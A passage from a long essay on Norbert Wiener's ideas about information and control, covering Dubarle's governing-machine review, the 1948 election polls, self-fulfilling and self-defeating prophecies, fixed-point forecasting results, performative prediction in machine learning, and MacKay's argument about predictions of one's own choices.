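Wiener's view of communication also led him to oppose official secrecy and the American habit of valuing information as something to buy, sell and store. He compared information to the workmanship in gold jewellery. A pawnbroker will always pay for the gold, but whether he pays for the workmanship depends on fashion and on who else wants it. A good commodity keeps its value as it changes hands, and two lots of it are worth twice as much as one, but a second copy of a message adds nothing for someone who already has the first.

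He supported this with physics, arguing that information, like entropy, isn't conserved, and that information tends to decrease in a closed system. The physics adds little to his case. A report locked in a safe may keep every letter for a century but become less useful because other people make discoveries and circumstances change. For the same reason, he thought stockpiled weapons would tie an army to an outdated way of fighting. He argued that "there is no Maginot Line of the brain" and that a country is safer if its scientists can keep learning.

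His best evidence came from the war. An integral equation he had helped to solve turned up in his own project and in at least two others, all at different levels of secrecy. Because the projects could not learn from one another, it took the equivalent of three separate discoveries for all of them to have the result. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more, and thought an enemy would have had to make considerable use of the work to do as much harm. This is one participant's estimate, but the harm he describes is easy to overlook because nobody sees the conversations that secrecy prevents.

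Wiener also thought that secrets about nature were the hardest to keep, because other scientists can investigate nature for themselves. In his view, the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and the United States revealed this by using it. He expected that capable scientists anywhere would then need only a few years to build their own. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but it had help from spies, so the case is not a clean test of his prediction.

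Even a few years may be worth having, and he admitted that a decade was a long time in this contest. He also accepted secrecy for messages that would soon be out of date, but he objected to treating research the same way. An order useful to a small unit for an hour or two needs a code that an enemy cannot break in that time and that the receiving officer can read in about two minutes.

Wiener's refusal in 1947 to share his wartime paper is consistent with this view, because he did not expect refusing to keep anyone ignorant. He told the missile researcher that he could "only protest *pro forma*" and was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue.

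### A tragic view of life

Wiener wrote that people are "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet", though he added that human decencies and values need not vanish in a shipwreck. He thought Americans had trouble accepting that the planet was doomed. Their parents brought them up on Santa Claus, and as adults they put their faith in endless progress. Wiener compared the settlement of the Americas to the Mad Hatter's tea party, where the guests finish the cakes at one place, move on to the next, and won't discuss what happens when they get back to the start. He preferred the outlook of Greek tragedy, in which Prometheus brings people fire, a real benefit, and suffers for defying the gods.

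Steve Heims, a physicist who wrote a biography of Wiener and von Neumann, stresses the existentialist side of this outlook in his introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book. He quotes a passage where Wiener likens heat death to the chaotic moral universe described by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Wiener says our main obligation is "to establish arbitrary enclaves of order and system". He thinks these enclaves won't last, but that having built them at all is the greatest victory possible.

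This heroic language is in some tension with Wiener's own theology. If disorder is only an absence, nobody can really be at war with it, yet he wrote of an arch enemy and of swimming against a torrent. He knew that the Augustinian position tends to slip into a covert Manichaeanism. His example was *Paradise Lost*, where he thought Milton had to give the devil some hope of winning, or the battle in heaven would have been no more interesting than a professional wrestling match.

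### From physics to ethics

Shannon, whose formula for information matched Wiener's, was wary of applying information theory to other subjects. In his short editorial *The Bandwagon* (1956), he wrote that the theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", partly through its connection with fashionable fields such as cybernetics. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's warning that the theory was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences. But Shannon did not want to forbid such borrowing, and believed that many of the theory's concepts would prove useful elsewhere.

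Other engineers were harsher. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, wrote that many of the people who first talked or wrote about the theory had not really understood it, and that most papers published on it through 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work. The historian Ronald Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, gives a reason for some caution about such verdicts. He treats the arguments over the theory's scope as "boundary work", in which specialists tried to enlarge their fields, expel intruders or keep outsiders from taking control. Engineers had professional reasons to want a narrow definition, and Wiener had reasons to want a broad one, which helps explain why they argued but doesn't settle who was right.

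Shannon's caution seems justified when people use entropy to judge societies. To calculate the entropy of the ten-particle bottle, we need a list of its 1,024 arrangements and the probability of each. Wiener never gave such a list for a society, and it's hard to see what it would contain. Counting people by occupation, by opinion and by income would give three different answers, and we couldn't use physics to choose among them.

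Measuring entropy wouldn't settle the moral question either. Wiener condemned the ant state, which is extremely orderly. If lower entropy were the aim, a society of fixed castes could score better than a free one. He valued order that leaves room for variety and learning, a preference he couldn't derive from entropy itself. Nor can anyone reduce entropy overall. Plants, people and machines all build order by increasing disorder somewhere else, so a flourishing city speeds up the general running-down that Wiener lamented.

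Heims raises a different difficulty, drawn from later physics. Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues in Belgium showed that a system far from equilibrium may settle into a more complex, stable pattern instead of returning to equilibrium. For example, a shallow layer of liquid heated from below can form regular cells of rising and sinking fluid without a Maxwell's demon to sort the molecules. Heims concludes that order arises more readily than Wiener supposed. He suggests replacing the heroic fight against entropy with a more cooperative effort, much of which happens by itself.

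Prigogine's result weakens the idea that living things and machines must always struggle for order. The second law still holds, since the liquid needs a steady supply of heat, much as Wiener's plants need the sun, and total entropy still rises. Heims acknowledges that he is extending Wiener's analogy when he argues from this result for cooperation with nature. But if physics cannot show that people ought to resist disorder heroically, it cannot show that they ought to cooperate with nature either.

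If entropy is only an analogy, Wiener can no longer claim that one law of nature underlies all his warnings. Most of the warnings hold without that claim. Secrecy still delayed the three wartime projects, and an executive surrounded by yes-men will still be badly informed. The distinction between the two devils depends on how opponents behave, not on thermodynamics. The claim about uniformity relied most on the physics, and it holds only in the narrower form that a ruler can steer individuals more easily when they all respond alike. Wiener had also called his enclaves of order "arbitrary", which suggests that even he did not expect physics to determine which ones were worth building.

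## Could a machine predict and govern a society?

On 28 December 1948, about two months after *Cybernetics* came out, Dominique Dubarle reviewed it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*. Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Hardly any computers existed yet, and Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, thinks Dubarle's technical knowledge came from Wiener's book and a few articles in a French science magazine. Dubarle still judged the new machines probably more important than the atomic bomb, and in the last third of his review he asked whether they could help to govern.

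Wiener translated this part for *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His version differs in places from the French original, which appears in *Règne machinal* (2021), an activist pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre.

### The best-informed player

Dubarle observed that markets and public opinion seem to have some statistical regularity. A machine might collect figures on production and trade, allow for how people react on average, and work out the most likely outcome. In Wiener's translation, it would also use the "quantities which it is possible to measure". The French phrase can equally mean the measures a government might take, and Triclot reads it that way. A governing machine would need to consider such measures too, because a ruler wants to know what each possible policy would lead to.

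Dubarle thought a machine could predict human affairs, even though they can be predicted only as probabilities. As proof, he cited the anti-aircraft predictor, which worked with probabilities. He used chess to show that a machine could also choose the best decision. He thought one could design a machine that never missed a mate in three and defeated any plan based on looking only four or five moves ahead. Von Neumann's mathematics of games connected chess to politics because it could treat the people and groups in a society as players.

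A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one coordinating all the separate decisions. It could make everyone else choose between ruin and planned co-operation without violence. To take an example that is not Dubarle's, suppose a government could foresee wheat prices a season ahead, and bought and sold accordingly. A merchant who bet against it would usually lose, and after a few seasons he would ask what the government wanted him to do. This would work even if the government's forecasts were often wrong, as long as they were better than his.

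Both of Dubarle's proofs are weaker than he thought. He described the predictor as finding the most likely position of a pilot who knows he is under fire, but Wiener's statistics did not cover a pilot who dodges on purpose. Although chess has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, Wiener estimated that the fastest computers could examine every possibility only two moves ahead in the time allowed for a move. If each side always has about 30 moves to choose from, there are about 810,000 possible sequences when each side makes two moves and about 729 million when each makes three.

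### Rules that change during the game

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. He thought that collecting and processing enough information would be hard, and that keeping the predictions stable would be harder still. If human affairs are treated as a game, the rules are incomplete and change over time, partly because the game creates new situations and partly because the players react to the results. Unlike a losing chess player, merchants who keep losing to the government's wheat forecasts can change the rules. They can hide their grain, trade in secret or support another government.

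Dubarle could see only two conditions that would make prediction stable. One was that most players be unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, perhaps with an organised effort to keep them so. Wiener translated Dubarle's word *inconscience* as "ignorance", but even well-informed people may fail to notice that somebody is steering them. The other condition was that people willingly leave their decisions to one or a few leaders to keep the game stable. Dubarle thought his century was wavering between endless turbulence and a political Leviathan that would make the all-powerful state of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes look like a pleasant joke. He feared a world state where deliberate injustice was the only possible basis for the "statistical happiness of the masses".

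Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he gave no derivation, and some forecasts are stable without either condition. An electricity company can publish its forecast of demand for Tuesday evening, and its customers will cook dinner as usual. They may know the forecast and they aren't deferring to anybody, but they have no reason to change their plans because of it. Dubarle's conditions are more plausible where people can gain by doing something the ruler doesn't expect, as they can in markets.

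Less than two years later he was much calmer. Triclot quotes him writing in *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for effective scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was still time to think about it.

### What went wrong with the polls in 1948

Dubarle's example of unstable prediction was the American presidential election of November 1948, when pollsters expected Thomas Dewey to beat President Harry Truman. Dubarle called it "un assez bon exemple" (a fairly good example), which Wiener translated as "a very good example".

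Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* compares the three main forecasts with the result, in percentages of the vote:

| Candidate | Crossley | Gallup | Roper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 45 | 44 | 38 | 50 |
| Dewey | 50 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Others | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

In a guide to polling published that year, George Gallup recalled the magazine *Literary Digest*, which had missed the 1936 result by 19 points, and wrote that a modern poll was highly unlikely to make an error even half as large. The Nation's *Media Misses Mark on Truman's Election* reprinted the passage. Gallup's figures for the two main candidates were within that limit, off by only five or six points, but he still picked the wrong winner. Moving five percentage points from Dewey to Truman would have made his forecast almost exactly right.

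In Time's *Situation Wanted*, Gallup attributed his error to Truman winning back many votes from Henry Wallace, a minor candidate, and to many undecided voters choosing Truman. The votes won back from Wallace can't account for much of the error, because all the minor candidates together finished only about one point below Gallup's forecast. Elmo Roper's figures were also out of date. He had announced on 9 September, nearly eight weeks before the vote, that he would report no more unless something significant changed.

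The Social Science Research Council quickly appointed a committee to investigate, and *The pre-election polls of 1948* (Mosteller, 1949) contains its report and the supporting studies. The committee blamed errors in sampling, interviewing, and forecasting, since the pollsters had misjudged the undecided voters and missed shifts late in the campaign. All three pollsters had used quotas, under which interviewers had to find a set number of people of each type but could choose which ones. The council had its own interests to protect, as social scientists were trying to persuade Congress to include them in the planned National Science Foundation, and the committee kept the quarrel over quotas from dominating its report.

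Poor sampling doesn't support Dubarle's argument, because it is a fault in measurement, and voters don't change their behaviour to stop pollsters from correcting it. Late changes of mind fit his argument better, but he was describing players who react to the results of the game, and a voter may change his mind because of a speech without thinking about the polls. Some Republicans may have stayed at home because the forecasts made Dewey look safe, but the errors the committee found could explain why the forecasts were wrong even if none did.

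At a pollsters' conference in June 1949, the statistician Stuart Rice suggested another reason why elections are hard to predict. According to AAPOR's *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (1949), he thought voters' feelings about two candidates probably follow a bell curve, with many people near the point of indifference. A small shift in opinion could then change the winner, and he thought this might have happened in 1948.

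If voters' opinions follow a bell curve, about two thirds of voters lie within one standard deviation of the average. If one candidate then leads by 52.5% to 47.5%, a shift in everyone's opinion of an eighth of a standard deviation towards the other candidate will exactly reverse the result (this calculation is not Rice's). American University's *Poll Watcher* reports that W. Joseph Campbell, who studied eight polling failures spanning nine decades, found that late shifts were a common theme.

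### Wiener's reply

Wiener thought Dubarle's machine too crude to take control by itself, but he feared that a person or a small group would use such machines to increase their power over everyone else. He also feared that political leaders might control people without machines, through techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been designed mechanically. If an organisation uses people only as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood. He applied this warning to government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations.

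The second fear makes his remark that the machine was crude much less reassuring, because a machine's inaccuracy doesn't protect people if officials act on its forecasts anyway. Wiener therefore agreed with Dubarle that cybernetics needed anthropologists and philosophers. He thought people should know what human nature is, what purposes are built into it, and "why we wish to control" it.

### Game theory and the Cold War

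Wiener thought that "a sort of *machine à gouverner*" (governing machine) was already working on both sides of the Cold War. He meant a mechanical technique of decision suited to a machine-like group of policymakers, not a computer that made policy. The technique was based on von Neumann's theory of games, in which each player looks for the best policy assuming that his opponents are also playing as well as possible. Shannon had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluated military situations, and Wiener took this very seriously.

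He believed that the Russians had also improved the theory by accounting for players' psychological limits, especially how easily they tire. For example, in a game where one player secretly chooses a face of a coin and the other guesses it, a tired chooser might pick heads 60% of the time. A guesser who notices this and always calls heads will win 60% of the time, but the chooser may notice the guesser's pattern too.

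Wiener admitted that his evidence about the Russians came from their deeds rather than their words, but he described no particular deeds. Many American game theorists worked for the military, notably at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force. That shows official interest in game theory, but not that the theory decided policy.

Wiener had criticised game theory itself in *Cybernetics*. He thought von Neumann's perfectly intelligent and ruthless player distorted the facts, because real people are neither complete fools nor complete knaves. He also pointed out that games with many players are usually unstable. Suppose three people must divide £100 by majority vote (the example is not Wiener's). Anna and Ben agree to take £50 each. Carl, who would get nothing, offers Anna £60 if she will leave him £40. Ben can then offer Carl £50, and so on. Whatever the agreement, two people can always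 do better by abandoning it. The theory correctly describes the quarrel but can't predict how it will end. Wiener used this point against the belief that free competition keeps a society stable.

A machine can play a game well without solving it in von Neumann's way. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned from experience to play draughts better. Such a machine scores each legal move on things like keeping its pieces and staying mobile, then chooses the move with the highest score. This method is more practical for Dubarle's purposes, since nobody has a complete theory of politics. But whoever uses it to govern still has to decide what counts as a good position.

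### A very slight hope

Some of Wiener's colleagues hoped that the new science would do more good by improving our understanding of people and society than harm by concentrating power. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he wrote in 1947, Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

He had statistical reasons for this as well as political ones. Bateson and Mead had urged him to spend much of his time on social and economic problems. He sympathised, but he didn't believe his methods could make enough progress to cure what was wrong with society. His position is bleaker than it first appears, because the good his colleagues hoped for depended on understanding society well, while a ruler could use machines to gain power without that understanding.

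His theory of prediction needs a long record made under constant conditions, but usable records in the social sciences are very short. He saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, the nineteenth-century invention that made steel cheap. Joining the two periods would lengthen the record, but the averages would describe neither. He compared this to widening a lens with uneven glass, which doesn't sharpen the image.

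Wiener returned to steel in *God and Golem, Inc.* The meaning of steel figures changes whenever an invention affects how people make steel or what they can use instead. He thought the rules of the economic game changed significantly about every ten years, and that it was neither useful nor honest to put precise values on such vague quantities.

Wiener also argued that the exact sciences had succeeded where the observer hardly affects what he observes, as when an astronomer studies the stars. He doubted that any community was quite the same after anthropologists had studied it, and he thought an investigation of the stock market was likely to upset the market.

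### What larger data sets can do

Governments and companies now have records on many millions of people. Whether these answer Wiener's complaint about short records depends on what someone wants to predict. Suppose an economist wants to know the average yearly change in household spending. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but good and bad years also move all households together, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With *T* years of data and a fresh random sample of *N* households each year, the typical error in the estimated average is

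√(2²/*T* + 20²/(*T* × *N*))

With ten years of data on 1,000 households a year, the error is 0.66 points. Increasing the sample to a million households a year reduces it only to 0.63, because a bad year affects all of them at once. Forty years of data on 1,000 households a year would cut the error to 0.33, but only if spending followed the same pattern throughout, and Wiener objected that it wouldn't.

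Large data sets help much more in predicting differences between people over a short period. A shop that wants to know which customers will buy coffee this week can learn from what thousands of customers bought last week. Wiener was thinking mainly about the course of whole economies and societies, and his complaint about short records applies much less to predictions like the shop's.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct for bias in who is asked or who replies. The *Literary Digest* received more than two million ballots in its 1936 presidential election poll. A random sample that large would be accurate to within about 0.07 percentage points 95 times in 100, but the magazine's forecast was off by 19 points. The usual explanation is that it chose its names from lists of car and telephone owners. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* tests that explanation against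 a 1937 Gallup poll and also examines which groups replied.

Frequent data help forecasters deal with changing conditions more than long records do. Rindzevičiūtė stresses that a cybernetic prediction adapts along with its surroundings, a reply that draws on Wiener's own theory of feedback. A government that receives new figures every week can correct a bad forecast before it does much harm. But it also has to make decisions that last for decades, such as where to build a railway, and weekly figures can't reveal an invention that nobody has made yet. Rindzevičiūtė cites the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that no good explanation can predict events that depend on knowledge people have not yet created.

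More data does less to answer Wiener's point about observers than his other points. A shop's record of card payments probably disturbs people less than an anthropologist living in their village, though some will pay cash if they know somebody is watching. But once a government acts on its forecasts, it changes the behaviour it is trying to predict, and more data may only give it more ways to do so.

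## What happens when people respond to a prediction about them?

A few months before Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics*, the Columbia University sociologist Merton (1948) described how a prediction can bring about the event it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, he imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. No bank can repay everyone at once, so when enough depositors believe the rumour and try to withdraw their money, the bank fails.

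Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Someone who predicted a bank's failure, for example, can then cite the failure as proof that he was right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error". He was mainly concerned with race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, and thousands took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton's evidence was that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where the unions had begun to admit Black workers. This is the right comparison, though other things may have changed in those industries too.

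In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails. For example, if a radio station forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and so prevent the jam. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper wrote of the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek legend in which a father abandons his son because of a prophecy that the son will kill him, and the son later kills him without recognising him. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, treats Popper's term as a new name for Merton's idea, but the term also covers predictions that prevent what they predict.

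A feedback machine can also respond to a forecast about itself, like the drivers. Suppose a guided missile's computer forecasts that the missile will pass 50 yards to the left of the target, and the steering corrects the course. The missile hits, so the forecast was wrong. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. But a forecast can change the outcome if it reaches something that can act on it.

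### Can a published forecast come true?

Morgenstern, an economist who later joined the Macy conferences, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can defeat them. In 1954, Herbert Simon answered him in an article on election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with market prices. They asked whether someone who can predict correctly in private can also do so in public.

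If *P* is the published forecast and *R*(*P*) is the result that follows it, the forecast comes true when *P* = *R*(*P*), which mathematicians call a fixed point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that both articles relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The theorem guarantees a fixed point if the quantities stay within limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

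For a vote share, a graph of the result against the forecast shows why. If the forecast is 0%, the result can't be lower, and if the forecast is 100%, the result can't be higher. The line therefore starts on or above the diagonal, where result and forecast are equal, and ends on or below it. If the line is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In such cases, stable prediction doesn't require either of Dubarle's two conditions, that people be unaware or hand over their decisions, because the forecaster has already allowed for how people will react.

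Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote after a published forecast of a tie. In a bandwagon electorate, where some voters like to back a winner, her share after a forecast *p* is

0.48 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5)

and a forecast of 0.475 comes true. In an underdog electorate, where voters turn towards whoever seems to be behind, her share is

0.48 − 1.5(*p* − 0.5)

and a forecast of 0.492 comes true. Now suppose a pollster knows neither formula. He publishes 48% and then, each week, republishes whatever his latest poll finds, which includes the voters' reaction to his previous figure.

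| Week | Published forecast, bandwagon electorate | Published forecast, underdog electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 43.1% |

Each week, the forecast's distance from the correct one shrinks to a fifth of its size in the bandwagon electorate, while in the underdog electorate it grows by half and changes sign, like the error of a gun that makes corrections 2.5 times too large. The remedy is also the same, a smaller correction. If the pollster had moved only 40% of the way from 48% towards the 51% he found, he would have published 49.2%, and the forecast would have come true. But to choose 40%, he has to know how strongly voters react, or learn it from several weeks of polls while their reaction stays the same.

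An electorate that reacts this strongly is an extreme case. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness. They note that published findings conflict on how strong the two effects are.

A pollster who knows the underdog formula has a good deal of power over the outcome. If he publishes the correct forecast of 49.2%, the candidate loses, but if he publishes 48%, she gets 51% and wins. When more than one forecast would come true, he can influence the outcome without publishing a false one. For example, a forecast that Merton's bank will survive or a forecast that it will fail would come true if everyone believed it.

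### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in their model, including how far the public will believe him. In 1964 the economist Kurt Rothschild extended their work to farm products. Palacio-Vera reports that the price in Rothschild's model reached equilibrium under certain conditions when the public forecast was perfect, but never when it was imperfect.

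Palacio-Vera's own model is less demanding, because people revise their expectations after each mistake. He divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam might, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe him. If everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can be correct even where no correct private one was possible, provided everyone fully believes the forecaster.

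Critics have also attacked the assumption of continuity. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a general model of market exchange, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The physicist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete choices.

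Barrow's objection is decisive when the prediction is about one contrary person. If a voter picks Smith whenever the forecast gives Smith less than an even chance of getting her vote, and picks Jones otherwise, no probability can be correct. But if 10,000 voters each switch at a different forecast, each switch moves the result by only 0.01 percentage points, and some forecast will be right to within that amount. The objection becomes serious again if they all switch at the same point, perhaps when the headlines change from "Smith behind" to "Smith ahead".

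*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes the broader objection that Simon's proof depends mainly on a claim that isn't mathematical. The theorem does assume that people respond to forecasts by a fixed rule. Whether they do is a question about society, and people who know that a pollster is allowing for their reactions may start reacting differently.

### Models that change their own data

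A company that retrains a model on new data faces the pollster's problem if the model's earlier predictions affected those data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its modern form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one unchanging source, whereas in performative prediction the data depend on which model people or institutions act on. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes a loop in which developers fit a model, the data shift in response, and the developers fit it again.

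Write *L*(*a*, *b*) for the average loss, or badness, of model *a*'s predictions on the data that appear when model *b* is in use.

- Model *a* is stable if *L*(*a*, *a*) ≤ *L*(*b*, *a*) for every alternative *b*. On the data it produces, no other model does better, so there is no reason to retrain.
- Model *a* is optimal if *L*(*a*, *a*) ≤ *L*(*b*, *b*) for every alternative *b*. This compares each model on the data that it would itself produce.

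Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. If this condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

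In the election, the model is the forecast *p*. If the loss is the squared error (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is the actual share, its slope is 2(*p* − *y*). That slope changes by 2 for each unit of change in either *p* or *y*, so γ and β are both 2 and the limit on ε is 1. In the bandwagon electorate, ε is 0.2, which is below the limit, and each week's error is a fifth of the previous week's. In the underdog electorate, ε is 1.5, which is above the limit, and the forecasts diverge.

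The stable forecast is also optimal in both electorates, because it has no error. This changes when the outcome for each person is yes or no. Suppose, as an invented example, that a school tells every pupil their chance of passing an exam is *p*, and the forecast encourages or discourages them enough to change their actual chance to 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Here ε is 0.8, so retraining converges. A forecast of 60% leads to a pass rate of 58%. If the school then forecasts 58%, the pass rate falls to 56.4%, and it eventually settles at 50%. Half the pupils then pass, as the school forecast.

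But the average squared error at 50% is 0.25, and no forecast the school could make has a larger one. If it told everyone they were certain to pass, 90% would, and the error would be 0.1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example of the same pattern, in which retraining converges to the model with the greatest loss when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

The school could also get an error of 0.1 by telling everyone they were certain to fail, because 90% of them would. The two policies are equally accurate, but one produces nine times as many passes, and preferring it requires someone to decide that passing matters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar distinction between wanting an accurate prediction and wanting to influence the outcome. A doctor who warns a patient of a likely illness hopes to prevent it, and if she succeeds, her prediction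 will look wrong.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make matters worse. Statisticians use "proper" scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score when she reports her true belief. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that when predictions influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from her belief. At the school, she would get the best expected score by announcing a 100% chance of passing, even though she believes that 90% would pass.

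### Calibrated forecasts without knowing the reaction

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returned to the 1954 question and removed two of its requirements. The forecaster doesn't have to know how people react, and a small change in the forecast may change their reactions abruptly. Before each forecast, an algorithm weights its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts. It then looks for a forecast at which the weighted errors add up to zero. After many rounds, it makes new forecasts by picking at random from the rules it has used. The average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

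This partly answers Barrow. A forecaster facing the contrary voter can alternate at random between giving Smith a 49.9% chance and a 50% chance. The voter will then choose Smith half the time, so the forecasts are right on average to within a twentieth of a percentage point. Yet each forecast is still useless, since she always votes for Smith after hearing 49.9% and never after hearing 50%. Perdomo proved that, more generally, a forecaster can pass every continuous test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

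He says someone who saw only the data might think such a predictor was simply very good and wasn't influencing anything. Merton described the same mistake in 1948.

Perdomo's proof assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not the information used to make them, so it doesn't cover people who change their records to get a better score. It also assumes that the way people react stays the same from round to round. Wiener's objection that the rules of social life keep changing applies to this assumption as much as it did to his steel figures.

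Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, asked what a developer can learn about future users of an app from its existing users when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions and the wider population defies them, so the developer's data make the predictions look more accurate than they are. They found a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. More surprisingly, they found that retraining on the distorted data can improve the guarantees about how well a model will predict for new people. They illustrated their results with real data on predictions that officials used when assigning people to job training.

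### A prediction I don't have to believe

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay, who contributed to a book on the nervous system that Wiener co-edited, asked what a prediction could mean for the person it describes. In a 1960 article in *Mind*, he assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is a predictable mechanism. He also assumed that it represents everything a person believes, so a belief cannot change without some change in the brain.

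Suppose a scientist has a complete description of Ruth's brain and works out that she will accept a job tomorrow. The reasoning here follows JLS's blog post *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (2011), which draws on an article by C. Tinker. The description is true of Ruth before she hears it. If she came to believe it, her brain state would change and the description would be out of date. Onlookers would be right to believe the prediction and wrong to disbelieve it, but the same isn't true of Ruth.

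The scientist could allow for the effect of telling Ruth by looking for a description that will be correct if she believes it, which is again a fixed point. Ruth would be right to believe that description, but she wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false.

MacKay concluded that no complete prediction of Ruth's choice has a claim to her "unconditional assent". In MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), this means assent that a person must logically give if they accept the theory and data behind a claim. For example, anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data must accept their date for the next eclipse. But Ruth can accept all of the scientist's theory and still have to make up her mind. MacKay thought this made her free even if her brain was completely determined.

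This argument is compatible with Simon's theorem, although Barrow saw an apparent conflict between them. Simon showed that there can be a forecast that comes true if people believe it, and MacKay denied that they are obliged to believe it. Feucht (1999) compares MacKay's logical limit to the physical limit in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but Heisenberg's limit applies to every observer, while MacKay's applies only to Ruth.

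The philosopher John Thorp objected that a computer could give someone predictions already adjusted for her reaction, and that she could often believe them without making them false. MacKay could accept this, since he was asking whether she must believe them. The philosopher William Hasker raised a harder problem. If the scientist intends to tell Ruth his prediction, he has to include the telling among the causes, and he may correctly predict that she will believe him. Her disbelief would falsify the prediction, but that would make no difference, because she isn't going to disbelieve it. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what Ruth is able to do with what reason obliges her to do. This reply saves MacKay's definition of freedom, but the definition doesn't guarantee the ability to choose otherwise, which most people also want.

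The strength of MacKay's argument also depends on how detailed the prediction is. Believing any forecast changes something in Ruth's brain, but it needn't change what she does. If she has drunk coffee every morning for 20 years, a forecast that she will drink it tomorrow will very likely come true whether she believes it or not. So the argument is strong against a complete description of her brain and much weaker against a rough forecast of one act, which is all that most institutions want.

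Hasker thought Ruth is free only if there is no binding prediction of her choice, "whether known to anyone or not". MacKay required only that none be binding on her. He accepted that a scientist who says nothing may be entirely right about what she will do. He wasn't discussing secret scoring, but the point matters there too. If a lender keeps a credit score from an applicant, she can't falsify it by reacting to it. Secrecy can therefore protect the score's accuracy, but it does so by taking away her chance to respond, perhaps by correcting a mistake or paying off a debt. Other applicants who saw their scores might tidy up their records without becoming any more likely to repay.

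MacKay's onlookers only watch, whereas a lender acts on the score. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate, but her score wrongly puts it at 20%. The lender charges her more, and the higher payments raise her chance of default to 20%. The score is now correct, though she never saw it. If the lender turns her down instead, there is no repayment record to check the score against. Field studies are needed to establish how often higher rates make a wrong score come true and how often rejections hide one. A lender can learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them anyway.

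## What limits on control did Wiener's successors find?

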